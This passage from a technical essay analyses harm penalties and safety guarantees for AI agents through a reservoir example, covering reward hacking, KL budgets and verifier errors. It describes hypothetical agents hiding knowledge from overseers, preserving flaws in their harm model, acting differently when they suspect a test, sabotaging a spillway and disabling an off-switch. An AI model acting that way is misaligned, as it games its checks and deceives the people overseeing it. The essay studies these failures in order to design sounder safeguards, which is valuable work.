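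An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine also describes, covers only the parts of the environment that affect the agent's utility. If designers compute the penalty from the agent's own forecasts, a false belief that the wells are safe never lowers its score. An agent could therefore be excellent at selling water and still be wrong about the wells. Designers can reduce this risk during training by penalizing the agent for losses that people find, at least for harms that show up in time.

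### Planners and learned models

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a world model from recorded experience and then plans by testing sequences of actions in it, perhaps millions of them. The model's errors are usually largest where it has little recorded experience, and this draws the planner towards unfamiliar plans. Suppose the planner is choosing the least harmful of 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar plans, all of which would truly cause a harm of 10. If the errors in estimated harm have a standard deviation of 1 for familiar plans and 5 for unfamiliar ones, the lowest estimate averages 7.5 among the familiar plans and −2.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner usually picks an unfamiliar one. Errors also build up over long plans. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step goes wrong at least once in about 40% of fifty-step plans.

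The usual reply is to penalize uncertainty as well. Designers train several models on different samples of the records and use the disagreement among their forecasts, u, as a stand-in for the size of the error:

cautious harm = estimated harm + κ × u

Suppose u matches the standard deviation of the errors exactly. With the weight κ (kappa) set to 3, the lowest cautious harm averages 10.5 among the familiar plans and 12.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner goes back to choosing familiar plans. But κ has to increase as the planner searches more plans. The lowest cautious harm averages 10 + u × (κ − c(n)), so once c(n) exceeds κ, the average is again lower for plans with larger uncertainty. With κ = 3, this happens after a few hundred plans of each kind. With a million of each, the lowest cautious harm averages 8.1 among the familiar plans and 0.7 among the unfamiliar ones.

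Disagreement among the models reveals only the errors they don't share. If no record contains a spoiled well, every model may predict clean water, which makes u zero. An uncertainty penalty also discourages harmless new plans, so if designers set κ high enough for a very wide search, the agent may only repeat what others have done.

### The agent's beliefs and the user's

Designers could compute harm from what the villagers expect instead of what the agent expects. The two can differ in either direction. The table gives the score, at λ = 2, for sending water through the drainage cut, which earns 45 and actually causes a harm of 30. For comparison, a slow release scores 20.

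| Who knows that the cut leads to the wells | Harm forecast by the agent | Harm forecast by the villagers | Larger of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | −15 | 45 | −15 |
| Only the villagers | 45 | −15 | −15 |
| Neither | 45 | 45 | 45 |

A penalty based on the villagers' forecast gives the agent a reason to withhold what it knows, because once the villagers learn about the cut, the best it can score is 20. This problem grows as the agent comes to know more than they do. A penalty based on the agent's forecast leaves out what the villagers know unless the agent believes them. Using the larger forecast accounts for any harm that either side foresees, but it also lets an unfounded fear block a useful plan, and the agent could still gain by persuading the villagers to lower their forecast when its own is too low.

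### Errors the agent has no reason to correct

An agent that simply makes a mistake usually gains from finding it. Suppose the reservoir agent thinks a fast release has a one-in-three chance of causing a harm of 30 and otherwise expects no harm. The expected harm is 10, so the release scores 50 − 20 = 30. The agent can give up 1 unit of reward to commission a survey that settles the question. If the survey finds a danger, the agent makes a slow release and scores 20. Otherwise, it makes the fast release and scores 50. With the survey, it averages 20/3 + 100/3 − 1 = 39, which is more than 30, so it commissions the survey.

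The incentive can reverse if a separate harm model computes the penalty. For example, that model might estimate the harm of a fast release at 10, while the model the agent plans with correctly estimates it at 30. If the agent doesn't report the error, it can score 30 with a fast release. If it reports the error and the designers fix it, its best option is a slow release, which scores 20. The agent may also be able to preserve the error by making fast releases only in storms that would have flooded the village anyway, so that the harm model's training data show no added damage from fast releases.

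An observer who sees the fast release can't tell whether the agent expected no flood or expected one and didn't mind. If the observer knows what the agent wants, its choices can reveal what it believes. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, one of which works better depending on a hidden condition. An experimenter varies how common the condition is and uses the point at which the agent switches treatments to infer its implicit estimates of their effects. But without knowing the agent's goal or making further assumptions, an observer can't infer its beliefs even in principle, because many combinations of world model and goal fit the same behaviour. With a partly aligned agent, the observer is unsure of the goal. Written reasoning can help. Levine notes that the investigators of the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 relied on transcripts of the AI agents' reasoning, though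 newer models increasingly reason without writing anything down.

### Taking the real world for a simulation

An agent can also be wrong about its whole situation. Suppose it takes the real reservoir for a simulation that the designers built to test it. If no village exists, no plan can harm one, so the expected harm of every plan is zero. The agent doesn't have to be certain of this. If it gives a probability p to the situation being real and earns its reward either way, the fast release scores

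50 − λ × p × 30

and beats the slow release whenever p is below 1/λ. At λ = 2, the agent only has to think a simulation more likely than not.

Such a belief may even be reasonable. Suppose the designers train the agent in 999 simulated episodes for every real one, and the agent can't tell them apart from its observations. A well-calibrated agent then sets p at 0.001, and the penalty prevents the fast release only if λ is above 1,000. More realistic simulations, which designers want for other reasons, make this worse.

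The designers can avoid the problem by computing harm as if the situation were real. The measured harm then no longer depends on the probability p, and the fast release has a measured harm of 30 in both tests and deployment. However, this rule requires a definition of "real" that the agent applies correctly. An agent may accept that the dam is real and still mistake the houses on its camera feed for test images.

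### Limits on what behaviour reveals

If harm depends on the agent's beliefs, an overseer would like to know those beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out how much behaviour reveals about them. It assumes that the AI is *grounded*, meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The *counterfactual harm gap* of an AI's decision is the probability, in the AI's model, that things would go well for a person (utility 1) under the baseline decision but badly (utility 0) under the AI's decision.

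Let b be the share of people for whom things go well under the baseline, and d the share for whom they go well under the AI's decision. A trial can measure both. The harm gap then satisfies

max(0, b − d) ≤ harm gap ≤ min(b, 1 − d)

The paper takes its bounds from Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, who published them in 2000 in an article now online as *Probabilities of Causation* (2013). However, the formula printed in the paper gives the range for a different event, in which things go well under both decisions. The version above fits the paper's definition of harm.

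For both treatments in the example from Richens and colleagues, b is 0.5 and d is 0.8, so the harm gap lies between 0 and 0.2. The true values are 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. One grounded AI could put the harm gap of treatment 2 at 0 and another could put it at 0.2, and no trial of the treatments would prove either wrong. Without a penalty, the two AIs would make the same choices. With λ = 2, the first AI gives treatment 2 a score of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is worse than the 0.5 for no treatment.

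If a cautious designer used the upper bound as the measured harm, the AI would leave every patient untreated at λ = 2, because the upper bound is also 0.2 for treatment 1. Cautious Bayesian methods instead weight the competing models by their probability, but the trial provides no evidence for favouring either model.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that without a trial, using observational data alone, the lower bound on a counterfactual probability of this kind is always zero. An overseer who only reads logs can therefore never establish that an agent did harm in this sense. If half the patients in the records received treatment 2 and half received nothing, with the same survival rates as in the trial, the upper bound is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35.

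The bounds in *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) show that combining a trial with records of what people chose can narrow the range. Anyone who survives in practice would survive under at least one of the options, so the harm gap is at least the survival rate in practice minus the survival rate if everyone received the treatment. Suppose doctors could recognise the patients who would die with treatment 2 but live without it, and left only those patients untreated. Survival in practice would be 90%, compared with 80% if everyone were treated, so the harm gap would be at least 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which is its true value.

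*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* also defines a *causal harm gap*, which is the probability that the other decision would have led to a bad outcome, given that the baseline decision led to a good one. For treatment 2, this is the probability that a patient who recovered untreated would have died if treated. The trial data are consistent with any value from 0 to 40%, and the true value is 20%. Behaviour reveals even less about some related beliefs. For example, an observer can never conclude from behaviour that an AI intends to be counterfactually unfair, meaning that it expects a person's outcome would have been different if they had belonged to another group.

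The paper's running example is a medical AI that moves to patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. In one model that fits all the training data, treatment A succeeds for 80% of these patients and treatment B for 20%. In another that fits equally well, A succeeds for 40% and B for 80%. The observer can conclude only that the AI's expected advantage of A over B is at least −0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the AI pursues a goal of its own that is met in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded outcome is good, this lower bound drops to −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's goal relates to the recorded outcome, the bound drops to −1, the bottom of the scale, and gives no information. An overseer of a partly aligned agent is somewhere between these cases. The bounds also assume unlimited data and no feedback loops, but a reservoir whose level affects the next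 release has a feedback loop.

### When the environment changes

Grounding covers only the environment in which the agent trained. Richens and colleagues prove that standard machine learning algorithms, whose objectives depend only on which outcomes occur, will pursue harmful policies after certain *distributional shifts* (changes in the conditions that produce the data).

In the example of the two treatments, suppose the designers notice that doctors prefer treatment 1 and add a small bonus for choosing it. The AI then moves to a hospital whose patients react differently, so that treatment 1 now cures 80% and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Survival is still 80% under each, so an objective based on outcomes scores them equally apart from the bonus. The AI therefore keeps choosing treatment 1, and one in ten of all the patients it treats is now killed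 by the treatment but would have lived without it. An agent with a harm penalty and a correct causal model of the new hospital would switch to treatment 2.

This is a good reason to include counterfactual harm in the objective, but the protection then depends on the agent having the correct causal model, which a trial at the new hospital couldn't supply by itself. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* adds that if an AI learns that something in its environment has changed but not how, an observer can't use its past behaviour to rule out any decision. For any two decisions, one model that fits all past data favours the first by the largest margin the scale allows, and another favours the second by the same margin. Partial information about the change narrows this range but may not be enough to predict which decision the AI will make. When the medical AI learns that the share of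 patients with high blood pressure has risen from 40% to 90%, the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

Suppose a city builds a second dam upstream of the reservoir. The agent may have made only slow releases for years and been correct in all its forecasts for the village. That record would be consistent with the agent now expecting a fast release to be harmless, because the new dam holds back the storm water, or disastrous, because both dams might release at once.

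## What mathematical guarantees cover, and on what assumptions

A designer who blocks one exploit may leave another open, whereas a theorem covers every plan available to an agent, including those nobody has thought of. But the theorem holds only under its assumptions, and these tend to concern the baseline, the description of harm and the world model, which are also what the exploits target.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

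A *proxy* is a score that designers can compute and use in place of the one they care about. With a harm penalty, the proxy is reward minus λ times measured harm, and the true score is reward minus λ times actual harm. When λ = 2, the reservoir agent gets a proxy score of 45 for sending water through the drainage cut, but its true score is 45 − 60 = −15. A slow release scores 20 on both.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true score. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and an agent that raises its proxy score can never lower its true score. An unhackable proxy would rule out shifted baselines, offsetting and redescription.

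This condition is hard to meet, because two scores can agree on every fixed plan and still disagree once the agent mixes plans. Suppose the agent can also release water at night, which earns 18 and causes a harm of 4 that the measure misses.

| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow release every day | 20 | 20 |
| Night release every day | 18 | 10 |
| Slow release on 70% of days, gates shut on the rest | 14 | 14 |
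| Gates shut every day | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank the slow release above the night release, and the night release above shut gates. But if the agent switches from the mixed policy to night releases, its proxy score rises by 4 and its true score falls by 4. To prevent this, the two scores must agree on the distances between plans as well as their order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can adjust the probability of each action slightly in any direction, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true score does. A proxy that leaves anything out will rarely meet this standard. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

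The result changes if the agent has to choose from a finite list of policies. Every true score then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies somewhat differently without being constant, but designers need to know a good deal about the true score to find one. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1, a proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that gives the rooms equal value is unhackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

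As a rule of thumb, a measure can safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing it counts. A measure that counts only flooded houses leaves out the wells, the orchards and the hospital road, so these would together have to matter no more than one house.

The definition is also strict in that it counts a proxy as hackable even if no agent would ever find the pair of policies that proves it. Skalse and colleagues concede that an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They conclude that designers should restrict the agent's policies or limit how hard it optimises, instead of relying on the reward function alone.

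*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a milder definition. The proxy has to correlate with the true score under some base policy, and hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy gets a lower true score than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that its repaired proxy isn't hackable in this sense. The value of this guarantee depends on how good the base policy is. Using the drainage cut counts as hacking if the base policy is a careful operator with a true score of 20, but not if it is an operator so careless that the true score is −20. The correlation also provides little reassurance, since measured and actual harm agree perfectly in the records of an operator who never opens the cut.

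Hackability means only that an exploit may exist. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use an economic model to predict where an agent will put in too little effort. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among several aspects of quality, some of which the designers never check. It is partly aligned because it gives some weight to the designers' goal and some to the evaluation. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into the unchecked aspects than the designers would want, and usually puts in less.

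For example, suppose the reservoir agent has ten hours to spend on protecting the houses and the wells, which matter equally. The quality of each one's protection grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, so five hours each would be best. If the designers check only the houses and the agent gives equal weight to their checks and to their goal, it spends eight hours on the houses and two on the wells. The total quality falls by only 5%, so the theorem predicts the direction of the neglect but not its severity.

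Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because pairs of tools interact in ways that need their own checks. If every tool and every pair needs one check, ten tools need 55 checks and a hundred need 5,050. A team that can run three checks per tool would cover 55% of the checks for ten tools and 6% for a hundred. This count treats all checks as equally important, but many pairs of tools may never cause trouble.

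### Sampling from a trusted policy

A quantilizer limits how hard the agent optimises by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction φ (phi) of a trusted policy's actions. Suppose the trusted policy does something harmful with probability ε. In the worst case, every harmful action ranks among the best, and then

probability of harm ≤ ε / φ

For example, if a dam operator makes a harmful decision once in 10,000 and φ is 1%, the agent in effect picks one of the best 100 decisions out of 10,000. At most one of those is harmful, so the risk is at most 1%. If φ is 10%, the risk is at most 0.1%. If φ is 0.01%, the bound is 100%, which provides no guarantee.

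Because the formula doesn't depend on measured harm, it applies equally to flooded houses, spoiled wells and losses nobody has thought of, provided the operator rarely causes them. It also limits the selection effect described in the previous section, since sampling from the best 1% is roughly as selective as choosing the best of a hundred plans. But it doesn't protect against harm the operator causes often. If the operator opens the drainage cut once in fifty days without knowing where it leads, ε is 2%, and at φ = 1% the bound is above 100%.

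Repetition weakens the guarantee. An agent with a risk of up to 1% per day has a risk of up to 63% over a hundred days, while the operator's risk over the same period is about 1%. The guarantee is weaker still for plans with several steps. Suppose disabling the spillway takes five steps, such as postponing an inspection and silencing an alarm, and the operator takes each of them on one day in a hundred. The probability that the operator takes all five in a row by chance is one in ten billion. An agent that samples from the best 1% of actions every day, and ranks them by where they eventually lead, could take all five with certainty, because each step might make up all of that day's best 1%. If the agent instead sampled from complete five-day plans, the probability would be at most one in a hundred million.

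Kosoy's protocol uses short manoeuvres but ranks them by the user's reports rather than by the agent's long-term goal. The user regularly estimates her chances of having succeeded or failed by each future date if she carries on alone. The AI samples short manoeuvres she might carry out and ranks them by how optimistic her report will be at the end of each one. Kosoy counts it as a failure if anything manipulates the user or falsifies her report, so her own estimate of her chance of failing soon serves as an upper limit on ε.

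Suppose she estimates that she has a 0.1% chance of failing within a week. With φ at 10%, the risk of corruption in a one-week manoeuvre is at most 1%. If an uncorrupted manoeuvre raises her long-term chance of success from 40% to 50%, her overall chance is at least 0.99 × 50% = 49.5%, even if a corrupted one always ends in failure. Ten such manoeuvres could bring the risk of corruption to nearly 10%, so each must improve her chance of success enough to outweigh its risk.

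The protocol depends on the AI having a good model of what the user would do and on the user judging her immediate risks correctly. An operator who doesn't know about the wells will report too low a risk, so the calculated limit will also be too low. Kosoy also accepts that an AI restricted this way might not compete with an unrestricted one.

### Distance from a trusted policy

Instead of sampling from a trusted policy, designers can penalize the agent for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*:

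KL(agent ‖ trusted) = average over the agent's actions of ln( agent's probability / trusted policy's probability )

The KL divergence between the agent's policy and the trusted policy is zero if the two are identical and infinite if the agent sometimes does something that the trusted policy never does. It is measured in *nats*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes limiting this divergence as the common method for leading language models, which developers first train to predict text and then train by reinforcement learning without letting them drift too far from the original predictor.

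A fixed price for distance gives way when the reward is large enough. According to a derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), an agent that pays β (beta) per nat does best with

agent's probability ∝ trusted policy's probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the operator makes a fast release once in 10,000 decisions and a slow one otherwise, and the fast release earns 30 more. With β = 10, the agent makes a fast release 0.2% of the time. If water becomes three times as valuable, the fast release earns 90 more and the probability rises to 45%. If it becomes ten times as valuable, the agent almost always makes a fast release. A fixed limit of 0.1 nats would keep the probability below about 2.3%, whatever the price of water.

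Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiment. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty became "swamped and ignored", and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They therefore gave the agent a fixed budget of nats for each episode.

Even a fixed budget fails if the trusted policy is only an imitation of the people the designers trust. Suppose the operator never opens the drainage cut, but an imitator trained on her records still gives that action a probability of 1% because its training data are too limited to rule it out. The imitation is good by the usual measure, with a divergence of only 0.01 nats between operator and imitator. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, yet opens the cut one day in a hundred. Its divergence from the operator is infinite because she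 never opens the cut.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows how an agent can exploit such doubts. They study an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of the operator's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One program imitates the operator perfectly. Another does the same until some event E that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both predict the same behaviour before E, so no data from that period can count against the second. If the second program is Δ (delta) bits longer than the first, its weight is smaller by a factor of at most 2 to the power Δ. After E, an agent can therefore pursue nearly the highest possible reward while diverging from the imitator by only about Δ bits in total, however long it continues.

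If Δ is 20, the imitator gives the second program about a millionth of the weight of the first, and the agent needs a budget of only 14 nats to follow the second program permanently. For the reservoir agent, E could be the first day the new upstream dam operates. More training data would help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

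They tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral, which played both a teacher and a student. The agent controlled the teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a divergence budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, and the scoring software rated silence as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward at every turn. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added very little. A separate language model judged the original teacher better than this agent in 89% of comparisons, and better than an agent with a 10-nat budget in 85%.

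Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that these models are too weak to test the theorem, and that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The result still supports the claim that agents can use a small budget to switch permanently to behaviour that people would almost never show. It also suggests setting the budget for a whole episode rather than per word, because the share of empty replies stayed the same or grew when the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the total budget.

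Other measures of distance can be worse than the KL divergence. *Total variation*, for example, adds up the differences between the two policies' probabilities. Under a limit on total variation, the agent raises the probability of only the actions that earn the most reward, even if the trusted policy would never take them. A limit on the KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the trusted policy gives zero probability.

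Neither measure distinguishes good changes from bad ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study language models that receive a reward when an automated checker accepts their answers. They note that a KL penalty bounds how much the model changes, but "not the direction of that change". Suppose the checker accepts half of the model's answers at the start, each accepted answer receives a reward of 1, and the penalty is 10 per nat of KL divergence. In their idealized model of training, the divergence then stays below 0.05 nats, and the share of answers that are wrong but accepted can change by at most 16 percentage points. A share that starts at 30% could end anywhere from 14% to 46%.

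They also prove that no method that relies only on the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing right ones. The argument applies to harm penalties too. A slow release and the drainage cut both have a measured harm of zero, and the training records would look the same whichever of the two spoiled the wells. Any correction based on those records alone would therefore suppress the harmless plan in one of the two cases.

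Designers need information from outside the measure, such as samples of well water. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a small language model had to replace a series of digits, but the checker looked only at the last two. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. When the researchers also audited a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of answers were correct. Such an audit could reveal a spoiled well, but not a wrong baseline.

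### A price for harm or a hard limit

Designers can also either penalise harm itself or set a limit on it. If they penalise it with weight λ, a large enough rise in the value of water can outweigh the penalty. If they instead tell the agent to maximise reward while keeping measured harm at or below 5, it will reject the fast release whatever water is worth. Kosoy's Hippocratic inequality is a hard limit of this kind.

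A penalty of λ per unit of harm can be as effective as a limit on harm if the reward has a maximum. Suppose no plan can earn more than 100 and every catastrophe has a measured harm of at least 1,000. Any λ above 0.1 then makes a catastrophe score worse than doing nothing. A useful plan that earns 20 and causes a harm of 10 remains better than doing nothing until λ reaches 2. The designers can choose any λ between these values, a range wide enough to allow for large errors. They don't need a list of all possible plans, but they do need to be sure of both the maximum reward and the minimum harm of a catastrophe. If the value of water has no upper limit, no λ is large enough to guarantee that a catastrophe scores worse than doing nothing.

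A price on harm and a limit on harm both rely on measured harm, but the limit relies on it more. With a price, the agent gains a little from every reduction in harm. With a limit of 5, the agent has no reason to reduce a harm of 5 to 1, and it will flood five houses for a small profit. It also matters a great deal whether a plan's estimated harm falls just above or just below the limit. If a fast release actually causes a harm of 30 and the agent's estimates have a standard deviation of 6, there is a 1.5% chance that at least one of a thousand versions of the release appears to meet the limit. With a million versions, at least one is practically certain to. The drainage cut meets the limit without any search, because its measured harm is zero.

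A limit must also apply to the right period. If the reservoir agent may cause a harm of 5 each day, it can cause a harm of 30 in six days. A limit on the total prevents this, but once the agent reaches that limit, it may not cause even a small and justified harm. Designers can combine the two methods by penalizing all harm and limiting the total. The penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid small harms, and the limit prevents large measured harm however large the reward, but neither stops an exploit that reduces measured harm to zero.

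### Cautious predictions from many models

To make an agent's uncertainty a reason for restraint, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the operator gives it. If three plausible models put the probability that the operator opens the drainage cut at 2%, 1% and 0%, the pessimistic imitator uses 0%, and an agent with any finite budget of nats never opens the cut.

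The imitator ranks the candidate models by their current probability and counts a model as plausible if its probability is at least α (alpha) times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true model is among the candidates and starts with probability w, setting α below δ × w gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true model always remains plausible. As long as it does, a limit on the distance from the imitator is also a limit on the distance from the real operator.

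The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. The sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, so it asks less and less often, but it may need help for a long time. A probability that fell as one over the square root of the number of decisions would satisfy this condition and still be 1% after 10,000 decisions. The more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that using several models may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible.

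The same selection of models can also limit harm directly. If the true world model is among the plausible ones, a plan's expected harm can't exceed the highest harm that any of them predicts. Suppose the agent has three models of where the drainage cut ends: the river (probability 90%, harm 0), a field (9%, harm 2) and the wells (1%, harm 30). The average harm is 0.48, so at λ = 2 the plan scores about 44. With α at 0.05, the agent keeps the river and field models, so the highest harm is 2 and the plan scores 41. With α at 0.005, it also keeps the wells model, and the score drops to −15.

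The guarantee therefore requires a small α, perhaps a very small one. If the true model starts with a probability of one in a million and the designers want to be 99% sure of keeping it, α has to be below one in a hundred million. With α that small, the agent also keeps many models that the evidence has nearly ruled out, and some of them may predict a disaster for almost any plan. If no model contains the link between the cut and the wells, the guarantee doesn't apply.

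This method also requires honest predictions, and a partly aligned agent may benefit from predicting too little harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose getting the predictions from a separate system that has no goals of its own. They would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after someone uses its predictions. The data would distinguish facts from claims. If the water company said that the cut ends in the river, the data would record this as the company's claim, and the predictor would infer whether it was true.

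The predictor can serve as a guardrail for other systems by blocking any action that would raise the log-odds of a specified harm too far above what they would be if the system abstained. For example, if the probability of a flood is 1% with the gates shut and 5% after a release, the release multiplies the odds by about 5.2.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind the guardrail. The main assumption is that dangerous predictors are rare. A predictor would let a large disaster through only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training does not directly reward this. If a disaster required errors on forty unrelated questions and each error had even odds, about one predictor in a trillion would make all of them. The assumption is plausible for a plot to take control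 of a country's water supply. But one wrong answer about where the drainage cut ends is enough for the guardrail to let the wells be spoiled.

Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes from their guarantee. They compare the predictor with the best conclusions anyone could draw from its data, not with the truth, and they assume that nobody has selected the data to mislead it. They list requirements for separating facts from claims but don't provide a finished method. The guarantee also covers only the predictor, and an agent that uses it may still have goals. If the reservoir agent has wrecked the spillway, a flood may be 90% likely whether or not the agent acts, so a guardrail that compares acting with abstaining would allow a fast release. The guardrail would have to block the earlier sabotage instead.

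### Proofs about a world model

*Guaranteed safe AI* refers to designs that aim for a proof instead of a penalty. They have three parts: a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model. For the reservoir, the specification might require the village's welfare to stay above 95 with at least 99.9% probability. The verifier would have to establish this for every storm in the model.

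Unlike the penalty, the specification refers to the village's actual welfare instead of a comparison with inaction, so the agent gains nothing by wrecking the spillway. High rewards can't outweigh the specification, and searching through more plans makes an estimate less reliable but not a proof. But the specification may be impossible to meet, for example if a drought will lower the village's welfare to 90 whatever the agent does. The designers then have to say how much the agent may add to the loss, which again requires a comparison with inaction.

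A proof also can't correct errors in the model it relies on. Suppose the verifier shows that the risk is at most 0.1% if the map is right, and the chance that the map is wrong is 1%. The total risk may then be as high as about 1.1%, and a stronger proof could not bring this limit below 1%. Engineers can often test the model of a bridge or a computer chip thoroughly enough for the proof to be useful. Testing the model of a village is much harder, because the people in it respond to what the agent does. The specification can also leave out the wells, just as a harm measure can. A proof that the houses stay dry would then be correct but would not show that the wells are safe.

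The table shows whether each guarantee would rule out the four kinds of exploit.

| Guarantee | Shifted baseline | Offsetting | Redescription | World-model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhackable proxy (rarely available) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quantilizer over whole plans | If rare under the trusted policy | If rare under the trusted policy | If rare under the trusted policy | Errors about harm, but not about the trusted policy |
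| Limit on distance from an ordinary imitator | Only in familiar situations | Only in familiar situations | Only in familiar situations | Only in familiar situations |
| Limit on distance from a pessimistic imitator | If the operator would never do it | If the operator would never do it | If the operator would never do it | Errors about harm, if the operator's true policy is a candidate |
| Highest harm in any plausible model | No | No | No | If the true model is a candidate |
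| Disinterested predictor as guardrail | If it blocks the tampering itself | If the specified harm allows no netting | No | Coordinated errors, but not honest mistakes |
| Proof about a world model | If the specification needs no baseline | If the specification allows no netting | No | No |

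## Experiments with agents trained under a penalty

A theorem can show that an exploit exists, but not that an agent will find it in training. Since 2018, researchers have tested whether agents do, first in small grid worlds and more recently with language models that write plans for getting around regulations. The agent's score alone can't reveal an exploit, because measured harm is low whether or not the agent causes actual harm. Experimenters therefore need a second measure, closer to the actual harm, that the agent never receives in training, but only some of the experiments have one.

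### Small grids

Krakovna and colleagues gave each of their grids a hidden performance score, based on whether the agent reaches its goal and does so safely. The agent learned over 10,000 practice runs, or *episodes*. One grid is the sushi restaurant. In another, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt and then has time to put it back. In a third, from Turner and colleagues, the agent can disable an off-switch that might otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal. The table shows what agents did when the penalty used relative reachability or the measure from attainable utility preservation (AUP).

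| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish off the belt | Keeps the vase safe | Leaves the switch alone |
| Initial inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Puts the vase back, in most versions | Disables the switch if only losses count |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Leaves the dish alone | Keeps the vase safe | Not run |

In the restaurant and vase grids, the penalty itself caused the misbehaviour. On a scale from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour), an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase. The starting-state penalties lowered the restaurant score to 0, and most of the initial-inaction penalties lowered the vase score to 0.

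Some versions of the initial-inaction penalty count only losses and ignore changes that the agent can reverse. With these versions of relative reachability, the agent left the vase off the belt because removing it incurred no penalty to offset. In the off-switch grid, penalties that counted both gains and losses kept the agent from disabling the switch, as Turner and colleagues intended. Turner's later off-switch tests showed that this protection also depends on the penalty's weight.

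A fourth grid compares large and small irreversible effects. A box blocks the way, and the agent can push it to the right or, on a shorter route, down into a corner where the box gets stuck. After either push, the agent can't return to the exact starting state. A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline was therefore at its maximum either way, and the agent pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines. With relative reachability or AUP, it pushed the box to the right.

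For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, so a score of 0 means that none of the eight prevented the misbehaviour. In the restaurant, the agent reaches its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the sushi, so even a tiny penalty can determine which it does. But choosing weights by hidden score makes the successes less convincing, because designers outside the laboratory have no such score to use. The researchers also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

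Krakovna and colleagues relaxed both of these conditions in 2020. They replaced the penalty with a bonus for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. To prevent interference, they counted only tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing from the start. In a deterministic world, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an initial-inaction baseline. They set the bonus's weight as high as they could while the agent still earned its full task reward, a method that doesn't require a hidden score. The agent also learned the effects of inaction from its own experience.

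When the researchers computed the bonus exactly, the agent caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. Without the baseline, it took the sushi in every episode. However, the exact method ran out of memory in a grid with only three boxes and three coins. A small neural network that approximated the bonus could handle this grid, but the agent caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus. In another grid, it broke the vase in about 12% of episodes, while the agent with the exact bonus never broke it. The researchers also held the network to a lower standard, choosing a weight at which the agent kept at least 90% of its task reward.

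None of these grids has an equivalent of the spillway. They show that a badly chosen baseline misleads even a simple agent, but they don't show whether a better planner would learn to manipulate a stepwise baseline.

### SafeLife

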